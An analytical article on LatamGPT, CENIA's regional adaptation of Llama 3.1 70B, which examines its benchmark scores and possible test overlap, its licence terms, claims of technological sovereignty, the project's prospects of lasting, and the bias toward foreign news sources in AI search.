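The training text almost certainly overlaps with CHOCLO to some extent, and most of that overlap would be harmless. Wikidata covers many of the same facts as Wikipedia, which is all over the web, and LatamGPT was meant to learn facts about the region. The overlap would be a problem if the 60 billion tokens of the second phase included CHOCLO's questions, or others generated from the same Wikidata links, because LatamGPT would then have been trained on test questions or similar ones that Llama had not been trained on.

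LatamGPT probably wasn't trained heavily on the test questions, since a model that was should score well above 39.5%. A small overlap between the training data and the test is much harder to rule out. Memorising the answers to about one in fifty of the questions would account for the 1.9-point lead, if LatamGPT would otherwise have got them wrong. CENIA does not seem to have published a check for overlap, and nobody else can run a full one without the corpus.

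### Why did it do worse on general tests?

Forgetting is the obvious possible explanation. The later version of vgaraujov's article calls it a hypothesis and makes clear that the comparison model was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. An earlier version of the article, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, treated forgetting as the explanation and described the comparison model as LatamGPT's "base".

This correction matters because Meta fine-tuned its Instruct model from the same base with its own data and methods, and LatamGPT never had that training. The 15.7-point gap on MMLU-ProX therefore includes any difference in quality between CENIA's fine-tuning and Meta's, as well as whatever LatamGPT lost in continued pretraining.

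Araujo still leans towards blaming continued pretraining. He points out that Meta's fine-tuning raised Llama's MMLU score only from 79.3 to 83.6, so fine-tuning should have raised LatamGPT's score slightly too. This is somewhat persuasive, especially given the team's own 10-point loss. But MMLU-ProX is harder than MMLU and involves more reasoning, so good fine-tuning could make more difference there. Araujo's argument also assumes that CENIA's fine-tuning worked about as well as Meta's.

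Formatting may also have affected the scores. MMLU-ProX and MGSM require the model to write out an answer that the scoring program can recognise, while HeadQA is normally scored by comparing the probabilities of the listed options. LatamGPT did worse on the written tests and about the same on HeadQA, as one would expect if some of its answers were badly formatted rather than wrong. A user reported on Hugging Face that the model could get stuck repeating the word "assistant", and it is unclear whether Araujo tested the files from before or after the team's update of 8 June.

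Testing the model after continued pretraining but before fine-tuning would settle this. If the base Llama scored well and this intermediate version did not, forgetting would be the cause. But CENIA has published only the fine-tuned model.

### How much do general models already know?

Araujo explains the CHOCLO result by saying that the training data of Gemma and Qwen never included facts about Chilean dishes or Peruvian traditions. That claim is too strong, because both models have fewer than half of LatamGPT's parameters, and smaller models tend to retain fewer obscure facts even when those facts were in their training data. Llama, which has 70 billion parameters, came within two points of LatamGPT without any help from CENIA.

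A larger comparison also suggests that general models contain a good deal of knowledge about the region. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, collected Wikipedia articles on the culture of 20 Latin American countries. A sociologist helped remove irrelevant categories, and a language model turned the remaining articles into 23,499 multiple-choice questions. One question is which day of the month Argentines and their neighbours traditionally eat ñoquis, a kind of potato dumpling (the 29th).

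The French model Mistral-large scored 85.4% on the Spanish questions about Latin America and 84.3% on the Portuguese questions about Brazil. GPT-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller and older models, scored 81.5% in Spanish. Even Llama 3.1 8B, with about a ninth of LatamGPT's parameters, scored 69.2%. These scores can't be compared with CHOCLO's, because picking an answer from a list is easier than producing one. Questions drawn from Wikipedia also favour models trained on Wikipedia, and they leave out much of what people know about their own towns and families.

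Karmim and colleagues found the bias that motivated LatamGPT. Every model they tested in Spanish did better on questions about Spain than on questions about Latin America. The difference was 10.3 points for Qwen2.5-14B but only 2.2 for Mistral-large, so a strong general model can close most of the gap without a regional corpus. PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, scored 82.0%, about the same as GPT-4.1-mini.

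The researchers, two of whom work at CENIA, also meant to include LatamGPT. Their results table has a blank row for it, with a note that scores will follow from the official release.

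## Does LatamGPT make Latin America less dependent on foreign AI?

LatamGPT's supporters base their case on identity and representation more than on test scores. When Gabriel Boric launched the model and spoke of being "at the table", he also said, "Here we're defending our identity and our right to exist," according to Rivero. AFP reported a related aim, to stop depictions of Latin America from always "looking the same".

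CENIA's leaders make a more practical argument. Rodrigo Durán, the executive director, told AP that the model is more accurate on regional subjects. In a Wired interview that Rivero quotes, Álvaro Soto predicted that a foreign model used to modernise Latin American schools would give examples featuring George Washington. He thinks the region can't wait for foreign companies to ask what it needs. He also compared Latin American academics to people who want to study magnetic resonance imaging but have no scanner.

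Llama's weights were already free to download, so researchers in Lima or Bogotá could experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model before LatamGPT existed. Few of them had experience training one, but CENIA's team now has that experience. Researchers outside the team would learn much more if CENIA also published the corpus and the version of the model from before fine-tuning.

### What would count as sovereignty?

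People who argue about AI sovereignty often mean different things by it (Levy Daniel, *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?*, 2026). In the strictest sense, a country is sovereign only if it owns everything it needs, from the chips to the finished model. No Latin American country is close to that. CENIA concluded in the 2026 edition of its regional AI index that none could become self-sufficient alone (TeleSemana, *ILIA 2026*, 2026). Brazil has roughly nine-tenths of the region's AI computing capacity, but Germany has 29 times as much as Brazil. About 85% of the countries have a national AI strategy, but only Brazil and Colombia have given theirs a budget.

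The index instead recommends shared public goods, such as LatamGPT. CENIA is recommending its own project, but the figures on computing and budgets support the general point.

Levy Daniel, a technology-policy researcher affiliated with the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina, describes a looser standard called "strategic interdependence". A state meets it if it can deliberately choose how it uses and governs AI, even while it depends on others for some parts. The state then has to decide which parts it must own and which it can safely rent or share. Canada's computing strategy specifies what the country needs to procure locally. LatamGPT's backers don't seem to have drawn up anything similar.

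### What happens if a supplier withdraws?

One way to test the claim is to ask what the region would lose if each supplier stopped cooperating.

| Layer | Main supplier | If the supplier withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Existing machines would keep running, but the region makes no substitute |
| Cloud | Amazon for training, Microsoft for running the model | CENIA could move the files to another provider, at a cost |
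| Base model | Meta | Downloaded copies would still work, but a new version might need another base |
| Copuchat | OpenAI | CENIA could connect the site to a different model |
| Training text | Regional partners, probably with some web text | CENIA would keep what it had, but updates would stop |
| Staff | Regional universities and research centres | The project would lose the skills it was meant to build |

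Dependence on foreign chips is the hardest to escape. At a session of LACIGF, the region's internet governance forum, one speaker said that companies like Nvidia control more than 85% of the world market for AI processors, and another, Carolina Aguerre, identified computing power as the main bottleneck (*Relatoria geopolitica de la infraestructura digital*). The planned centre in Arica would reduce LatamGPT's need for American cloud companies, but it would also run on Nvidia chips.

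LatamGPT's training text and staff are its most regional parts. The text is fairly secure, since nobody abroad can withdraw it. The project could more easily lose its staff, because many of the region's best AI researchers leave for better-paid jobs in richer countries, as Brookings warns.

An organisation that runs its own copy of LatamGPT is also less exposed to a supplier's decisions than one that pays for access to ChatGPT. OpenAI can change its prices, retire a model or close an account, but a downloaded model keeps working. A downloaded copy of Llama gives the same protection, however. Most of this independence comes from Meta's decision to publish Llama's weights, and LatamGPT adds regional knowledge to the Llama model.

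### What Meta's licence allows

Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) is generous in most respects. It lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the model worldwide for free, and Meta can't withdraw these rights at will from users who keep to the terms. Developers also own the changes they make to Llama, but this ownership is of limited value to CENIA because its changes are adjustments to Meta's model weights and can't be used without them.

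Anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence, display the words "Built with Llama" and start the name of any adapted model with "Llama", which is why the published file is called *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0*. Companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 need separate permission. A Latin American start-up that grew that large later would not need this permission.

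The bans in Meta's use policy on military uses, espionage and the operation of critical infrastructure matter more for sovereignty. They would hardly affect a school, but a state electricity company could not use LatamGPT to help run the grid, even if its own country's laws allowed it.

Meta can end the licence of a user who breaks its terms, and that user must then delete the model. The licence also ends automatically for anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property. A publisher that gave LatamGPT its books would therefore lose the right to use LatamGPT if it sued Meta on those grounds over the same books. Only California's courts can hear disputes about the licence.

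The Llama 3 licence banned using the model's output to improve rival models, but *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (kemitchell, 2024) shows that Meta dropped the ban in version 3.1. CENIA could therefore use LatamGPT's answers to help train a successor on another company's base model. If CENIA distributed that successor, its name would still have to begin with "Llama".

### Is it open source?

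Not by the usual definition. Linna (2026), in *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT*, uses the term on the European Commission's own open-source site, as many journalists do. But the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, rejects it for the whole Llama 3 series. Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* objects that the licences discriminate against some users and restrict what people may use the model for. LatamGPT carries the Llama 3.1 licence, so both objections apply to it. (The article also mentions a ban on users in the European Union, but the 3.1 licence contains no such ban.)

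"Open weights" is accurate. A freer licence alone would not let outsiders reproduce LatamGPT, because they would still need the unpublished corpus.

CENIA could avoid many of these restrictions by choosing another base model for its second version, and Meta itself now offers one. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released in August 2026, has an Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use. It can also run on a computer with a single consumer graphics chip, whereas LatamGPT needs several expensive ones.

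However, Meta kept the weights of a more powerful model, Muse Spark, private, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. A project that adapts other companies' models can only start from what those companies release. Several companies now release good models, so no single company can block a second LatamGPT, but CENIA has no say in what they release.

### Were the backers open about the foreign parts?

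Levy Daniel complains that the project's backers "barely mentioned" Llama and Amazon's cloud at the launch, although the website's FAQ covers both, and that they did not mention Copuchat's use of OpenAI's technology. She thinks it is misleading to present the model as a milestone for sovereignty without mentioning its foreign components, though she doesn't object to using them, since training from scratch is expensive.

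The complaint is fair about the speeches but less so about the documents. Access Partnership's *Launch of the first open large language model for Latin America*, a consultancy's summary of the event, lists Amazon Web Services among the presenters and Llama 3.1 as the base model. Llama also appears prominently in the model's documentation on Hugging Face, as the licence requires. But the same page includes the claim that the model "strengthens technological sovereignty", with no explanation of which kind.

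OpenAI's role in Copuchat matters less than Meta's role in the model. Levy Daniel describes the site as a way to collect training data, but its questions seem to have gone into the Trueque benchmark instead. CENIA could have collected them with any competent chatbot. OpenAI's role would matter more if its answers had shaped Trueque's reference answers, but vgaraujov describes the benchmark as human-reviewed, which lowers that risk.

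### Can a small regional project last?

Levy Daniel's other main criticism concerns the project's goals. She argues that if LatamGPT can't compete with the leading models, most people will keep using those models, and Latin America will still be a consumer of foreign AI. She also asks who in the region has the computers and engineers to use what CENIA releases, and how long contributors can keep volunteering.

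Rivero partly answers this. He thinks LatamGPT should be compared with a Latin America that builds nothing, rather than with OpenAI. By that standard, a research network across 15 countries and practical training for hundreds of people are worth having even if few members of the public ever use the model. He also counts new computing centres as a gain, but that claim is weak because the Arica machine does not seem to be running yet.

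Rivero is less hopeful that the project will last, because its budget is tiny, governments change, and rich companies can cheaply adapt their own models to Latin American text. He compares LatamGPT with a fibre-optic network that UNASUR, a union of South American states, announced in 2009 to reduce the continent's reliance on internet routes through the United States. After political disputes and funding shortfalls, the network never materialised, and UNASUR collapsed in 2019.

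The comparison is useful but too pessimistic about what already exists. LatamGPT 1.0 will keep working even if every government loses interest, whereas a half-built cable carries no traffic. The danger is that the model will become outdated, because without new training it will have no information about the next election, and newer general models will keep improving.

The agreements between governments are unlikely to prevent this. Costa Rica's memorandum with Chile adds no financial commitments and lasts one year, with automatic extensions up to four, according to El Ciudadano's *Latam-GPT Project*. Governments can easily sign such an agreement and then neglect it. The Microsoft credits are more useful in the short term, but they pay for computing on an American company's cloud.

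Levy Daniel wants a public discussion across Latin America about what the region can realistically own. *La receta para una inteligencia artificial con sabor latinoamericano* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), an article from the digital-rights organisation Access Now, also discusses the region's technical priorities, with LatamGPT as its starting point.

### What else could the region build?

Vladimir Araujo, who ran the independent tests of LatamGPT, suspects that its data will stay useful longer than the model. New open models quickly replace old ones, he argues, while a regional corpus can improve any model and good benchmarks can test it. One way to use such a corpus is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to a model to help it answer a question. A Peruvian archive, for example, could then update its collection without retraining the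 model.

This is a strong argument, but Araujo overstates it when he calls such data "the kind of asset that doesn't expire". Laws, slang and public figures change, so somebody has to maintain the data. The benchmarks are already public, but outsiders can't use the corpus until CENIA releases it, and the partners' agreements may not allow every kind of reuse.

Brookings discusses a cheaper way to adapt a model, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's grids of weights, the adapted version is:

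W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one, so together they contain far fewer numbers than W. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, W can be an 8,192 by 8,192 grid, which has about 67 million numbers. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows tall, they have about 262,000 between them, or 0.4% as many.

Brookings imagines separate adapters for Argentine tax filings, Brazilian instant payments and Chile's public health insurance, each trained in days. Developers could remove an adapter that made the model worse at mathematics and get the original model back, which is attractive given LatamGPT's poor general scores. Small adapters are probably less suited to absorbing 300 billion tokens of new material. Like LatamGPT, they inherit the base model's biases and its way of splitting words.

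Levy Daniel suggests that the partners could instead press the leading AI companies to train on the regional corpus. That would reach far more people than LatamGPT is likely to, because so many already use those companies' products. But the companies would decide how much of the text to use and what to charge for the result, so the region would be better represented in the models without gaining any more control over them. CENIA could press the companies and still maintain its own model, if its partners agreed.

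Switzerland took the most independent route by training an open multilingual model from scratch. Brookings treats the model as proof that this is feasible with sustained public money and strong central coordination. Latin America currently has neither, and a training run on the scale of Llama's would far exceed LatamGPT's budget. Training from scratch also removes only the dependence on another developer's base model, and a country that does it may still buy foreign chips.

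SEA-LION, Singapore's project for Southeast Asia, is a closer comparison because it also serves many countries and languages. Brookings attributes SEA-LION's success to centralised governance and substantial resources. LatamGPT is also fairly centralised, with CENIA in charge, so money may be the bigger difference.

Chile's PatagonIA shows what a narrower focus might achieve. It did respectably on the cultural quiz by Karmim and colleagues, but the quiz tests knowledge, so the result doesn't show how far PatagonIA reduces dependence on foreign suppliers.

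### The problem of news

Better training data would not necessarily change where an AI system gets its news. A model's weights contain nothing about events after its training, so a chatbot asked about this week's protest in Lima has to search the web.

In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested how search engines and AI systems with web search treat local media. They wrote one question for each of 1,901 news events from April and May 2025 in nine Latin American countries. They sent the questions to three search engines and four AI systems, in English and the local language, from simulated locations in the United States and in the country where the event took place. For each response, they calculated what share of the news outlets in it were based in that country.

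For people searching from home in their own language, the search engines returned only 41.3% domestic news on average. All four AI systems returned less, with gaps ranging from 3.6 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 11.6 for Perplexity's Sonar. Brazil and Argentina were the only countries where the domestic share averaged more than half in every system.

Most of the reliance on foreign outlets was therefore already present in ordinary search results. If CENIA connected LatamGPT to Google or Bing, the model would receive results with the same bias toward foreign outlets. It might choose better among them, but it couldn't use a Peruvian newspaper that the search engine never returned. The researchers conclude that better models or language skills may not automatically solve the problem.

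The study did not test LatamGPT, and the AI systems it did test are old by late 2026, so the exact gaps may have changed. The comparison is also uneven, because it uses cited sources for GPT-4o-mini but retrieved sources for the other systems. More domestic news is not always better either, especially where a government controls the press. Still, the study points to a form of dependence that discussions of base models and clouds tend to leave out. Reducing it would require changes to search indexes and ranking, or direct agreements with local publishers.

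### Who is using LatamGPT?

On 27 July 2026, the project's LatamGPT page on Hugging Face showed 891 downloads over the previous month and 41 likes. Wayra, the small text-scoring tool, had about 1,980 downloads. These numbers are modest for a project with dozens of partner institutions, but downloads measure use poorly, because one download could serve a whole ministry and an automated test can add to the count without anybody using the model.

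People can also rent LatamGPT through the hosting service that lists it, without downloading it. The service offers a version with 8-bit weights, which take up about 70 gigabytes instead of 140. Renting partly answers Levy Daniel's question about who has the necessary hardware, but users who rent the model give up some of the independence of running it locally.

Brookings wrote in November 2025 that several Chilean municipalities were testing LatamGPT to reduce school dropout and improve public health services. Those trials must have used an early version, since CENIA had not yet published the weights. No results seem to have appeared, although small municipal projects often go unreported.

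Most other uses are still plans. Digevo announced its customer-service programs at the launch. Digital Watch's *New UNESCO and CENIA agreement targets AI literacy and ethical standards* reports that LatamGPT "will aid education ministries" and UNESCO's regional AI observatory. The case studies in Microsoft's agreement are still to come, and TeleSemana noted in October that the agreement did not yet amount to a finished application for companies or the public. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a named service built on LatamGPT with published results.
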